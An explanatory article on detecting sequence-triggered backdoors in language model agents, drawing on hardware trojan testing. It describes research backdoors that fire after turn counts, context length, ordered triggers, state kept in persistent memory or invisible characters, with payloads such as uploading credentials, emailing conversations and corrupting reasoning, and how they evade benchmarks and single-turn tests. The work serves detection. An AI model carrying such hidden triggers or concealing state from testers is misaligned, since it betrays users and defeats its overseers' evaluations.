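# Detecting sequence-triggered backdoors in language model agents with methods from hardware security

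## What is a sequence-triggered backdoor, in a chip and in a language model agent?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a system and that appears only under a particular condition. A sequence-triggered backdoor appears only after several events have occurred, often in a set order, and none of these events has a visible effect alone. Engineers have studied such mechanisms in computer chips since the 2000s, usually calling them trojans. More recently, researchers have trained similar behaviour, usually called a backdoor, into language model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. Both kinds are hard to find by testing, because the system behaves properly unless a test happens to include the full trigger.

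### Trojans in chips

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry. Its trigger is the condition that activates it, and its payload is what it then does, such as corrupting a result, leaking a key or disabling the chip. Behnam (2018), in *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust*, notes that an attacker can add a trojan at almost any stage between specification and manufacture. He thinks attackers prefer the design stage, or the point when a designer adds another firm's circuit blocks, because neither requires access to a factory.

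*MERO*, a 2009 paper by Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues on generating tests for trojans, gives a small example of each generic kind. A combinational trigger depends only on the values present at one moment. In the example, the payload corrupts a node S, a point in the circuit that carries a 0 or a 1, whenever three other nodes have the values a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1 at the same time. A sequential trigger depends on what has happened over time, so it needs storage. The example uses a 3-bit counter. At each tick of the chip's clock, the counter goes up by one if a = 1 and b = 0, and otherwise keeps its value. When it reaches a set count, the payload corrupts S. Three bits give eight values, so eight occurrences of the condition are enough to set the trojan off.

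On the last of those occasions, a and b have the same values as on the earlier ones, when nothing happened, so a tester who looks only at the current inputs cannot tell the occasions apart. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that an intelligent attacker also picks conditions that rarely arise during a test but do occur over long hours of use.

### State, and a machine with three states

The system's state differs between those occasions. The state is everything from the past that can affect what the system does next. In the example, the trojan's state is the number in its counter. The standard model of such a system is the Mealy machine, which George Mealy described in 1955. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state, a finite set of inputs and a finite set of outputs. One rule gives the next state and another gives the output, and both depend on the current state and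 the current input.

For example, a machine with states 0, 1 and 2 might start in state 0 and receive one of two inputs, "match" or "other", at each step. In states 0 and 1, a match produces normal output and moves the machine to the next state. In state 2, a match produces the payload and returns the machine to state 0. The input "other" always produces normal output, but its effect on the state depends on the design. In a holding trigger it leaves the state unchanged, so any number of irrelevant steps can separate the matches. In a resetting trigger it returns the machine to state 0. The sequence match, other, match, match therefore produces the payload in a holding trigger, but leaves a resetting trigger in state 2, one match away from the payload.

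Whether a trigger holds or resets its progress greatly affects how long a tester must wait for it to fire by chance. Suppose each step has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of matching. A trigger that needs a single match fires after 100 steps on average. A holding machine that needs three matches takes 300 steps on average, while a resetting machine, which needs three matches in a row, takes 1,010,100. The 3-bit counter is a holding trigger, so it is one of the easier sequence triggers to fire by chance.

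### A language model agent and its past

A language model is a large set of fixed numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them to turn text into probabilities for what comes next. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) defines an agent as a model coupled to a harness. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that assembles its input text, runs tools, and stores whatever must be kept after a single call.

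*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to run a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness executes any tool call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can involve hundreds of these rounds. When the user sends a second message, the harness includes the whole earlier conversation in the new prompt.

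It has to go back in, since the model keeps nothing between calls. *Phronix* (2026) describes the model as "stateless and stochastic", with memory coming from the loop around it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers the same thing in practical terms: they must send the full history every time. (A beta option lets Anthropic's service hold a conversation for a short while, which changes who stores the text but not the model's dependence on it.)

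A record of an agent's past can therefore be kept in several places outside the weights. One is the transcript, which contains the messages, tool calls and tool results of the current session. A session is one conversation that begins with a fresh context. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once, so Codex uses compaction, which replaces a transcript with a shorter substitute once it passes a certain length. An early event may then be kept only in summary, or not at all.

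Persistent memory is stored text that later sessions can read. According to *How Claude remembers your project*, each session of Anthropic's coding agent starts with instruction files written by people and up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of notes the model wrote in earlier sessions. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model requests file reads and changes, and the developer's application carries them out. *Memorix* (2026) describes three ways stored text reaches the model. The harness inserts rule files in full before work begins, ordinary files enter only if the agent opens them, and some systems look up fragments by similarity while the agent runs.

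An agent's surroundings can also hold a record of past events. *Planarian* (2026) counts files, running processes and the condition of outside network services as parts of an agent's environment state. A half-finished database update, for example, is such a record even though nobody meant it as memory.

An agent with these pieces fits the Mealy description fairly well. The state is the transcript, the persistent memory and the surroundings. The input is the next user message or tool result, the output is a reply or a tool call, and the harness and tools update the state. The fit is loose because models usually sample their output, so the same state and input can give different results on different runs. It is also loose because the number of possible states, though finite on any real computer, is far too large to list.

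Chips and agents also differ in where a trigger's progress is stored. The chip attacker adds a private counter. A model's weights do not change during use, so a backdoor in the weights cannot keep such a counter. At each call, the model has to compute from the prompt text how far the sequence has progressed, unless something in memory or the environment records it. This is an inference from how agents work, not a measured result, but it is encouraging for testers, who can usually read and edit text more easily than the inside of a finished chip. Their access is not always complete, since the compacted history in Codex, for example, now includes an encrypted item that the user cannot read.

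### Who tampers, and who has to decide

This section considers an organisation that downloads a model, or fine-tunes one (trains it further on its own data), when someone else may already have tampered with it. The organisation has the weights and can run any tests it likes before deciding whether to deploy the model. In *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) explain that many organisations use an existing agent because training a specialised one from scratch is expensive. They also point out that the trigger may lie in the user's instruction or in the agent's surroundings, such as the presence of a specific file in a directory.

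*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the organisation relies on benchmark scores. The attacker publishes the model and controls its training, but not the customer's prompts, environment or monitoring. Once the system date reaches a chosen year, the backdoored agent makes the tool call that the user wanted and adds a second one that uploads the user's credentials. Across six tampered versions of two small open models, the payload appeared between 99.6% and 99.9% of the time when the full trigger was present (the attack success rate), and at most 0.6% of the time without the trigger (the false activation rate).

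Benchmark scores did little to reveal the backdoor. Averaged over 18 benchmarks, the tampered versions of the larger model scored within 0.6 percentage points of the original. Tampered versions of the smaller model lost about six points, which a careful customer might notice, but a lower score is weak evidence of a backdoor because ordinary fine-tuning also changes scores. On one tool-use benchmark, the larger model's score dropped by a similar amount whether or not its training data contained the backdoor.

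An agent can behave maliciously even when its weights are clean. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, treats an agent's behaviour as a function of its weights, current input, environment, stored memory and harness. An attacker can plant a conditional instruction in the memory or a plug-in, and the resulting tool calls may look identical to those caused by a backdoor in the weights. Deleting the planted text fixes the problem only if the weights are clean. Microsoft distinguishes a further case, malware in the code that comes with a model, for which conventional scanners are the first line of defence. The subject here is backdoors in the weights, but memory still matters because it is one of the places where a trigger's history can accumulate.

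### The sleeper agents of 2024

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), is the best-known demonstration that such backdoors can last. They trained models that behaved helpfully in evaluation and harmfully in a particular context. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), one trigger was the current year in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), and another was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The backdoors survived a range of the safety training methods used at the time.

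That result applies to the models and methods of early 2024, and each trigger was a single condition, like a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 in a chip. Detection of single triggers has since improved. In February 2026 Microsoft reported a scanner that searches a model's weights for likely trigger phrases, with a low rate of false alarms on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. It also relies on finding a phrase, and a trigger condition that builds up over four turns and two tool results may not contain one.

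### Why a sequence weakens ordinary testing

Chakraborty and colleagues inserted counters of different lengths into three standard benchmark circuits, applied 100,000 random inputs, and recorded trigger coverage, the share of sampled trojans that the inputs activated. In the circuit s15850, coverage was 94.2% for trojans with no counter, 76.6% for counters with 8 states and 48.6% for counters with 32. Coverage barely changed in the other two circuits, and in one of them it stayed at 100%. A longer counter therefore hides a trojan only when the condition at each step is already rare, because the tester then needs many lucky inputs instead of one. The trojans tested all used holding triggers that counted a single repeated condition, which is a mild case.

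The most obvious problem with testing agents is that many tests ask only one question in a fresh session. Each of these tests starts the machine in its initial state and stops after one step. A trigger that needs three user turns cannot fire, no matter how many such tests the tester runs.

Longer tests remove that obstacle, but there are too many possible sequences to test them all. If a tester distinguishes 1,000 kinds of message, there are a trillion ways to fill four turns, even before counting tool results. Matsuoka likewise says that the space of tests becomes combinatorial when triggers depend on tool output, on the set of tools available or on state built up over several turns. He adds that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify it for use inside a different harness.

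The count of a trillion may be too pessimistic. Microsoft found that backdoors in language models are often imprecise. Part of the trigger phrase can activate them, and in some models a single token (a word or piece of a word) is enough. Experiments are needed to determine whether sequence triggers are equally imprecise. If they are, an incomplete or out-of-order sequence would sometimes activate the payload, and ordinary testing would catch more backdoors than the count suggests.

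Chip testers have faced the circuit version of this problem for years. They construct inputs that repeatedly produce rare conditions, prove that no input sequence can reach a given state, and measure side effects such as power consumption. Each method depends on something that circuits provide, whether a complete list of nodes that read 0 or 1, a manageable set of states, or a trusted copy for comparison. An agent with downloadable weights provides only some of these. Researchers have not yet adapted the full set of methods to agents, so for each method one has to ask what it requires from a circuit and whether an agent has a substitute.

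## What sequence-triggered backdoors have been built in language models?

Researchers have built backdoors in language models that are triggered by two phrases in different messages, the ninth turn of a conversation, three events in a fixed order, or conditions that arise over several sessions. Each trigger is a small state machine, from which a tester can work out the shortest sequence they would have to reproduce. The measured rates at which backdoors fire also matter, because Microsoft found that single-phrase backdoors often fire on part of their phrase. If sequence-triggered backdoors similarly fire on part of their sequence, a tester can catch them without finding the whole sequence.

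### Two phrases in separate messages

In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models Against Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) split a trigger between two user messages. The model refuses any request once both halves have appeared, but should answer normally when only one has. The idea comes from secret sharing, a cryptographic method that splits a message into pieces that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined. Tong and colleagues report that the positions of the halves make no difference, so the trigger has four states: neither half seen, only the first, only the second, and both. The model can read the trigger's state from the transcript, which contains both messages.

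They tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B using rare letter pairs, personal names placed before a message, and strings chosen by a search algorithm as triggers. With both halves of the trigger present, the backdoored Mistral models refused in 79% to 99.7% of trials and the Llama models in 63% to 99.7%. One half alone made the Mistral models refuse in at most 11% of trials. In the worst Llama case, the second half alone caused a refusal in 60% of trials, compared with 89% for both halves together. A tester who happened to enter that half could have detected the backdoor without knowing that the other half existed. Another Llama version refused about a third of the requests that contained no trigger.

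### Counters

Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, built a backdoor triggered by the number of turns in a conversation instead of a phrase. The model answers normally for eight turns. From the ninth turn on, it gives a fixed reply chosen by the attacker. As a state machine, the trigger is a counter that runs from 0 to 8 and goes up by one with each user message, whatever its content. The software around the model marks each message to show who is speaking, and the model can infer from these marks how many turns have passed.

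Across four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the payload appeared on 98.10% of the turns where it should and was absent from 99.96% of the others. On two collections of conversations unlike the training data, the figures were 91.73% and 98.95%. Later turns usually come with more text, so Lu and colleagues tested on one model whether the backdoor depended on the turn number or the conversation's length. On the ninth turn, it fired 97% to 99% of the time, whether the conversation had about 1,800 tokens or 3,900. On the eighth turn, with about 3,800 tokens, it did not fire in 99.84% of cases.

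A tester can trigger this backdoor with one nine-turn conversation on any topic. Lu and colleagues argue that the need for long conversations still favours the attacker, because a tester with a fixed budget must then run fewer and less varied ones. They are right about the tradeoff, but varied conversations don't help detect a backdoor that only counts turns, so a tester who suspects one loses little by giving up variety. An attacker could also choose a later turn, though the conversations in this experiment had at most 15 turns.

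The hybrid version is harder to find. It fires only if the conversation has reached the ninth turn and the current message contains a rare two-letter keyword. When both conditions were met, it succeeded in 95.6% to 98.7% of cases, depending on the model. When they weren't, the model behaved normally in at least 99.98% of cases. Testing suspicious keywords in fresh sessions won't trigger the backdoor, even if the right keyword is among them, because each new session restarts the turn count.

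Lu and colleagues also tried a less noticeable payload, in which the model cuts its answers to one sentence from the ninth turn on. GPT-4 scored these answers 1.9 to 3.3 points lower on a ten-point scale than those of the clean models. A user could easily assume the model had just become terse.

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input in tokens as the trigger. One version fires at or above a set length, another only within a band of lengths, and a third at one exact length. All three succeeded at least 96% of the time on single inputs, across the models tested. A single long input is a combinational trigger because earlier inputs don't affect whether the backdoor fires. In an agent, length becomes a sequential trigger because the harness adds every message and tool result to the prompt, so an ordinary conversation will eventually be long enough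 to fire the backdoor.

Wen and colleagues simulated such conversations with a payload that emails the conversation to the attacker. The model made the malicious tool call in 1% of 100 trials below 500 tokens and in 37% of 46 trials between 500 and 700 tokens. From 700 tokens on, it made the call with the right contents in 75% of 32 trials. They call this a proof of concept, which seems right given so few trials.

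Length triggers also fire at lengths near the intended one. A backdoor meant to reveal the system prompt at 64 tokens did so in 15% of trials at 60 tokens and 55% at 63, and reached 100% only at 67. If triggers in other models fire over a similarly wide range, a tester can try lengths several tokens apart without missing an exact-length trigger entirely.

The blur probably comes from how the model represents length. Wen and colleagues tested a backdoor set to fire at 90 tokens on texts of 30 to 60 tokens. When they tripled the distances that the model computes between tokens, without changing the words, the backdoor fired every time. Shifting all the positions by the same amount had no effect. A tester with access to the weights might be able to stretch these distances to make a short conversation imitate a long one, but the experiment covered only one model and the simple task of sorting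 news articles.

They also combined length with a keyword. In their first attempt, the model began to respond to the keyword even when the input was too short. In a second attempt, training aimed at this fault largely removed it. A trigger's precision thus depends partly on the attacker's effort, so testers cannot assume that a trigger will be imprecise.

A backdoor can also keep its count outside the model. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes one that counts how many of eight ordinary words the user has mentioned. After one or two, the model's answers remain correct. After three or four, the model leaves out a necessary step in its reasoning. After five or six, it makes a false step but still gives the right answer, and after seven or eight, both the reasoning and the answer are wrong. On three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of reasoning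 problems, the last stage succeeded in 92% to 99% of cases on average, and the two middle stages in 76% to 96%. Changing the order of the words made little difference.

A controller in the surrounding software, rather than the weights, does this counting and adds a hidden token to the prompt to set which stage the model acts out. Without the hidden tokens, the last stage appeared in about 1% of cases on one set of problems and about 50% on another. The weights alone therefore contain something closer to a combinational trigger, with the hidden token as its condition. If an organisation ran the downloaded weights in its own harness, the count would never advance. The organisation might notice the four extra entries that the attacker has to add to the model's vocabulary, which are easier to look for than eight everyday words.

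Imu and colleagues also describe an earlier attack from 2026, *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*. It keeps a lasting count of a trigger's occurrences and stays dormant until the count meets a set condition.

### Three triggers in order

*Chain-of-Trigger* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that, unlike these counters, depends on the order of events. The backdoor is in an agent that shops in WebShop, a simulated online store, and the attacker wants the agent to buy the most expensive item. The first trigger is a rare letter pair in the user's request. It makes the agent take a wrong action, which leads to a page that contains the second trigger. The agent then takes another wrong action, which leads to a page with the third.

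Qiu and colleagues tested the backdoor on 393 trajectories (records of an agent's steps through a task). When the triggers appeared in order, four text models of 7 to 8 billion parameters took the attacker's action 95% to 100% of the time at every step. For a fifth model, which also reads images, the paper gives conflicting figures for the third step, 100% and 75%.

If the next trigger is missing, or a later one appears without the earlier ones, the agent should abandon the sequence with what Qiu and colleagues call a rollback action. In the main tests with incomplete chains, the text models took the attacker's action in at most 4% of cases. Three of the four models rolled back at least 95% of the time. The fourth, Llama 3.1, rolled back in only 57% of cases when it saw the first and third triggers without the second. In the rest, it did something other than the attacker's action or the rollback.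 With a different keyword and shopping goal, the backdoor was less precise, and the first two triggers alone produced the third malicious action in 20% of cases.

The rollback suggests a resetting trigger, but Qiu and colleagues did not test whether the chain can resume after a rollback. They also did not present all three triggers in the wrong order. In their misordered cases, a later trigger appears without an earlier one.

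The triggers in this backdoor are not independent, because the backdoor's own actions take the agent to the pages that contain the second and third triggers. It is therefore misleading here to say that a resetting trigger takes far longer to fire by accident than a holding one, since that comparison assumes independent events. A tester who supplies the first trigger does not need to supply the other two, as long as the test shop has the same pages as the real one. Replacing the shop with canned responses would probably break the chain. The agent also takes its first wrong action after a single trigger, so a tester could notice the backdoor well before the chain is complete.

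An agent's performance on normal tasks does little to reveal a backdoor. One backdoored agent completed 68% of normal shopping tasks, compared with 56% for the same model after clean training. Two of the other models did better after clean training, but their scores were very low either way.

### Progress kept in persistent memory

A count kept only in the transcript is lost when the session ends, so the attacks in *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) store the attacker's progress in persistent memory. The paper specifies these attacks as Mealy machines. The main attack steals information from an agent that never has file tools and network tools in the same session. Its machine has four states and takes three yes-or-no inputs about each session: whether the trigger string is present, whether the agent has file tools, and whether it has network tools.

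| State | Condition for moving on | What the agent does | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untriggered | The trigger string is present | Writes the string and the new state to memory | Waiting to collect |
| Waiting to collect | File tools are available | Reads the target file and saves its contents to memory | Waiting to send |
| Waiting to send | Network tools are available | Sends the saved contents to the attacker | Finished |
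| Finished | None | Nothing more | Finished |

If the condition is not met, the machine stays in the same state and keeps whatever it has saved, so this is a holding trigger.

Dai and colleagues tested it over five sessions. The trigger string appears once, in the user's first request. In the second session, the agent has no file tools and must leave its stored progress unchanged. In the third, it has file tools and copies the file's contents into memory. In the fourth, it has no network tools and must again leave its progress unchanged. In the fifth, it sends the data. The harness puts the memory into each session's prompt, and the model reads its state from that text.

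They ran 100 of these episodes with the trigger string and 100 without it, three times over, on each of four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. All five sessions went exactly to plan in 71.7% of triggered episodes for Qwen2.5-7B, 82.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, 88.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and 94.7% for Ministral-3-14B. Most failures came in sessions where the agent had to act rather than wait. Llama made no mistakes in the first two sessions but failed at the collection step in 15% of episodes.

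Without the trigger string, the agents took some step of the attack in 0% to 7.3% of episodes and tried to send data in at most 0.7%. Ministral, which carried out the attack most reliably, also had the highest rate of stray steps. If its episodes are independent, a tester who checked the memory and tool calls in 50 ordinary episodes would have about a 98% chance of seeing at least one stray step. The same test would probably find nothing in Qwen2.5-14B, which had no false activations in 300 episodes.

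A tester would find this trigger's sequence of sessions much easier to hit by chance than its string. A tester who already knew the string could choose at random for each session whether to include it and whether to offer file tools, network tools or neither. The first session needs the string (a chance of 1/2), the second needs file tools (1/3) and the third needs network tools (1/3), so three sessions would complete the attack one time in 18 if the model followed the machine perfectly. But testers don't know the string, which has five random characters and so about 916 million possibilities if it uses letters and digits.

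Dai and colleagues built three more machines in the same way:

- One can collect the data from either files or email. It succeeded in 74% to 99% of episodes, and one model took some step of the attack without the trigger in 12%.
- Another checks whether the stolen record is out of date and, if so, discards it and goes back to collecting. Over seven sessions it succeeded in 26% to 91% of episodes.
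- The last waits until it has seen three pieces of bad business news, in any order. It succeeded in 97% to 100% of episodes.

The last machine may be the most reliable because it never loses progress and always has all its tools, though it also runs for only three sessions. The main machine also worked in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. It had an 85% success rate with both models tested, and some step activated falsely in 10% of episodes with one model and 3% with the other.

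The attack requires a harness that automatically adds the stored text to every new prompt. If a tester switches memory off, or empties it between sessions, the machine never gets past its first step. Dai and colleagues also tested each step separately, using memory they filled in themselves.

### Progress hidden in the model's own answers

Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026) showed in *Position* that a model can carry state between sessions in the text it produces, even if its memory is emptied. They call this implicit memory. For example, a user might ask for some code today and paste it into a new session next week to have it changed. If the model put hidden marks in the code, it can read them in the new session.

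Their example, which they call a time bomb, is triggered by eight signs that a business is in financial trouble, such as a net loss, a tax lien or missed wages. Its state is eight bits, written in invisible characters. At each interaction, the model sets a bit to 1 if it was already 1 in the incoming text or if the matching sign has just appeared. When all eight bits are 1, the model recommends an invented cryptocurrency. The machine has 256 states, and the signs can appear in any order.

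This kind of memory is append-only, so the model can add information but cannot reliably remove it. If the model could erase bits, a text that came back with two bits set could be either the latest version, with a third bit erased, or an older copy from before the third sign appeared, and the model could not distinguish them. A time bomb therefore has to be a holding trigger, which helps a tester, although progress is still lost whenever the user goes back to an older copy.

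Salem and colleagues fine-tuned six open models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The payload appeared in 90.1% to 98.4% of cases when all eight bits were set, and in 1.3% to 1.9% when at least one was not. They also wrote the attack into the system prompts of other models without changing the models' weights. GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on activated the payload correctly at least 99% of the time and falsely in at most 0.2% of cases. Models without reasoning activated it falsely in 13% to 29% of cases.

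These figures describe single steps, in which the researchers placed a random earlier state in the input and checked what the model did with it, without following a whole chain of interactions. The fine-tuned models combined the old and new bits perfectly in 89% to 91% of cases. If the eight signs arrived one at a time, and each of the seven handovers had an independent 90% chance of being right, all seven would succeed only 48% of the time. This estimate is rough because some errors, such as setting a bit too early, make the trigger more likely to fire. The bad-news machine in Dai and colleagues' work, which adapts this design, did complete whole chains, but it has only three conditions and stores them in ordinary memory.

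To reproduce the gradual build-up, a tester has to feed the model's answers into later sessions with the hidden characters intact. Software that strips these characters would erase the progress. A tester who guesses the theme might not need a sequence, because the rule for setting bits implies that one message mentioning all eight troubles should trigger the backdoor immediately.

### Where each trigger keeps its state

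Researchers planted all of these backdoors in laboratory experiments, mostly in models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, and measured them on tasks and tools that they controlled. Wen and colleagues state that they tested no deployed commercial system. The rates are evidence of what an attacker could build, but not of whether anyone has released such a model. A real attacker might accept a much lower success rate in return for fewer false activations, which would make the backdoor harder to catch than these figures suggest.

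Where a trigger stores its progress determines what a tester has to control. Compaction could also affect triggers that rely on the transcript, since it may reduce the number of turns the model sees.

| Backdoor | What it waits for | Where the state sits | Holding or resetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Two phrases in separate messages | Transcript | Holding |
| Lu and colleagues | The ninth turn, with or without a keyword | Transcript, through the marks around each message | Holding |
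| Wen and colleagues | A certain length of context | Length of the prompt | Holding above a threshold; a growing conversation can pass a band or an exact length |
| Imu and colleagues | A number of different words | Controller outside the model | Holding |
| Qiu and colleagues | Three triggers in order | Transcript | Probably resetting |
| Dai and colleagues, main machine | A string, then file tools, then network tools | Persistent memory | Holding |
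| Dai and colleagues, version check | The same, with an up-to-date record | Persistent memory | Holding while it waits; returns to collecting if the record is out of date |
| Salem and colleagues | Eight signs in any order | The model's own answers | Holding |

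## How do chip testers find trojans that fire only under rare conditions?

A chip tester who suspects a trojan does not know its trigger and cannot try every candidate. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that c880, a benchmark circuit with only 451 gates, has about a billion possible triggers of up to four nodes. Their method, MERO (short for "multiple excitation of rare occurrence"), repeatedly produces each condition that could be part of a trigger, so that all the conditions of the actual trigger are likely to occur together at some point. Most later test generators build on MERO or try to fix its flaws.

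### Finding the rare nodes

An attacker can build a rarely met condition from rare nodes, which are points in the circuit that seldom take one of their two values. To find them, the tester simulates a clean version of the circuit with random test vectors, each of which sets every input to 0 or 1. A node's signal probability is the share of vectors for which it is 1. Chakraborty and colleagues used 100,000 vectors and counted a node as rare if one of its values appeared for at most 20% of them. By this standard, 297 of the 1,010 nodes in the circuit c2670 were rare.

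*ATPG Binning and SAT-Based Approach to Hardware Trojan Detection for Safety-Critical Systems* (BasakChowdhury, Banerjee and Bhattacharya, 2018) gives an example of a circuit with six inputs. One node is 0 only when inputs 1 and 2 are both 0, and a second is 1 only when inputs 3 and 4 are both 1. Each of these happens for a quarter of all input vectors. A third node is 1 only when inputs 3, 4, 5 and 6 are all 1, which happens for one vector in 16. A trojan that fires when all three nodes take these values needs only one vector in 64, because the second node is always 1 when the third is. Multiplying the three probabilities as if the nodes were independent would give one in 256. Dependence can also work against the attacker, since two nodes that need opposite values from the same input can never form a trigger.

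### Flipping bits

With the list of rare nodes and a pool of random vectors, MERO builds a shorter test set:

1. For each random vector, count the rare nodes that take their rare value, and sort the vectors so that those with the highest counts come first.
2. Take the vectors in this order and flip their bits one at a time. Keep a flip if it increases the number of rare nodes that take their rare value, ignoring nodes that have already done so N times.
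3. Add the altered vector to the test set if it brings at least one rare node closer to N.
4. Stop when every rare node has taken its rare value N times, or when the vectors run out.

The target of N comes from manufacturing tests, which check chips for faults such as a node stuck at 0. The N-detect rule requires a test set to catch each fault with at least N different vectors, because engineers found that this also catches more defects of other kinds. MERO applies the rule to rare values instead of faults.

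### How often should a trigger fire?

Chakraborty and colleagues justify the rule with a short calculation. Suppose a trigger needs q nodes to take their rare values together, which have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_q respectively. If the tester applies T vectors, the first node takes its rare value T·p₁ times on average. For this average to reach N, T must be at least N/p₁. So T = c·N/p₁, where c is 1 for the shortest such test set and larger for longer ones.

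If the nodes are independent, the whole trigger has probability p₁·p₂·…·p_q for each vector. Multiplying this by T cancels p₁ and gives the expected number of times the trigger fires:

S = c·N·(p₂·p₃·…·p_q)

With N = 1,000, c = 1 and every probability equal to 0.1, the tester needs 10,000 vectors. A trigger with two nodes then fires about 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 times. A trigger with four nodes fires about 1,000 × 0.1³ = 1 time on average, so there is still a 37% chance that it never fires. The expected number of firings rises only linearly with N, but each further node divides it by ten, so at eight nodes it is 0.0001.

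Flipping bits works better than applying more random vectors because it raises the probability of each rare value. Suppose it doubles how often each rare value appears in the test set, from 0.1 to 0.2. The tester then reaches N = 1,000 with 5,000 vectors instead of 10,000, and the expected number of firings for a four-node trigger rises from 1 to 8. This example still assumes independence, which flipping may disturb, but it shows how a shorter test set can activate more trojans.

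### What MERO achieved

Chakraborty and colleagues tested MERO on eight benchmark circuits. For each circuit, they generated random trojans from rare nodes and discarded those that no input could activate. They then measured trigger coverage, the share of trojans activated, and trojan coverage, the share whose effect also reached a point the tester can observe. In c2670, random vectors activated 92.6% of four-node trojans but exposed only 30.3%, because the corrupted value usually didn't reach an observable point.

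The averages over the eight circuits, with N = 1,000, were:

| Trigger size and measure | Standard manufacturing tests | 100,000 random vectors | MERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nodes, trigger coverage | 74.6% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Two nodes, trojan coverage | 58.1% | 88.2% | 94.0% |
| Four nodes, trigger coverage | 19.7% | 88.7% | 93.5% |
| Four nodes, trojan coverage | 13.4% | 72.3% | 82.8% |

MERO's test sets had 14,534 vectors on average, about 85% fewer than the random sets. This reduction is more dependable than the gain in trojan coverage, which for four-node triggers comes entirely from two circuits, c2670 and s15850. On the other six, coverage averaged 85.0% for random vectors and 84.0% for MERO. In c6288, random vectors activated 99.9% of the four-node trojans, compared with 92.5% for MERO. Matching a much larger random set is still useful, but on most of these circuits MERO did not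 reach trojans that random testing missed.

Chakraborty and colleagues varied N, the number of repetitions, in two circuits and found that coverage levelled off at around N = 200. In another circuit, c432, they accounted for the payload by also favouring vectors that made more nodes observable, and trojan coverage rose by 6.5%.

All of these circuits are small, with at most 6,500 nodes. The tests also rely on a golden model, a trusted reference whose outputs the tester can compare with the chip's. For circuits with stored state, they rely on full scan, which lets the tester read and write that state directly. The tester can then treat each stored bit as one more input and test the circuit as if it had no history.

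### Why the counters were easy to catch

Full scan lets a tester reset all of a chip's stored state except the trojan's own. The tester loads and reads stored bits through a path called the scan chain. *TAAL* (2019), a paper on trojans that steal the keys used to lock a chip's design, points out that the trojan's storage cells cannot join this chain because a standard fault test would reveal the change.

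MERO nevertheless did well against the counters that Chakraborty and colleagues inserted into three of the circuits. For counters with 32 states, MERO's mean trigger coverage was 92.6%, compared with 82.3% for random vectors. Nearly all of the difference comes from one circuit, s15850, where MERO raised coverage from 48.6% to 79.8%.

One reason these trojans were comparatively easy to detect is that their counting condition involved only two nodes. By the formula above, such a condition occurs about 100 times when every probability is 0.1, which is enough to fill a 32-state counter. A four-node condition would occur about once. If the vectors were independent, even a counter that needed just eight occurrences would fill in only about one test in 100,000.

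The counters also keep their progress, which suits MERO because it generates vectors without regard to their order. Chakraborty and colleagues expect similar results for any trojan that moves through its states in a line and never goes back, even if each step has a different condition, as long as the conditions are equally rare. They add that coverage may change if the state machine has loops.

A resetting trigger has such loops, and a short derivation shows why it takes so much longer to fire by chance. Suppose each step matches with probability p, independently of earlier steps, and let E_k be the average number of steps needed for k matches in a row. The machine first needs k − 1 matches in a row, which takes E_(k−1) steps, and then one more step. If that step does not match, the machine returns to the start and needs another E_k steps on average. Therefore:

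E_k = E_(k−1) + 1 + (1 − p)·E_k, which simplifies to E_k = (E_(k−1) + 1)/p

With p = 0.01 and E₀ = 0, one match takes 100 steps on average, two in a row take 101/0.01 = 10,100, and three in a row take 10,101/0.01 = 1,010,100. That last figure is more than 3,000 times the 300 steps a holding trigger needs.

By the same formula, better test vectors help more against resetting triggers. If the tester raises the probability of each match from 0.01 to 0.1, a holding trigger fires after 30 steps instead of 300, ten times sooner. A resetting trigger fires after 1,110 steps, 910 times sooner.

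The hardware literature describes at least two forms of resetting trojan. In one, described in *A Novel Tampering Attack on AES Cores with Hardware Trojans* (2020), a counter returns to its initial state unless the same condition occurs at consecutive steps. A tester can try to trigger this trojan by applying every test vector several times in succession. If one vector meets the condition, repeating it completes the sequence, provided the tester keeps the chip's ordinary registers the same each time without resetting the trojan. The number of vectors applied grows only in proportion to the length of the count.

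*TroPUF* (2026) includes a harder case, in circuits that identify a chip by its individual responses to inputs called challenges. One trojan fires only after three specific challenges arrive in the right order, and any deviation resets it. Repeating a single vector does not help. Even if a test set of MERO's average size contained all three challenges, it would allow about three trillion ordered sequences of three vectors. Another *TroPUF* trojan counts uses of the circuit, so a tester can trigger it with enough inputs of any kind, much as with the language model backdoor that waits for the ninth turn.

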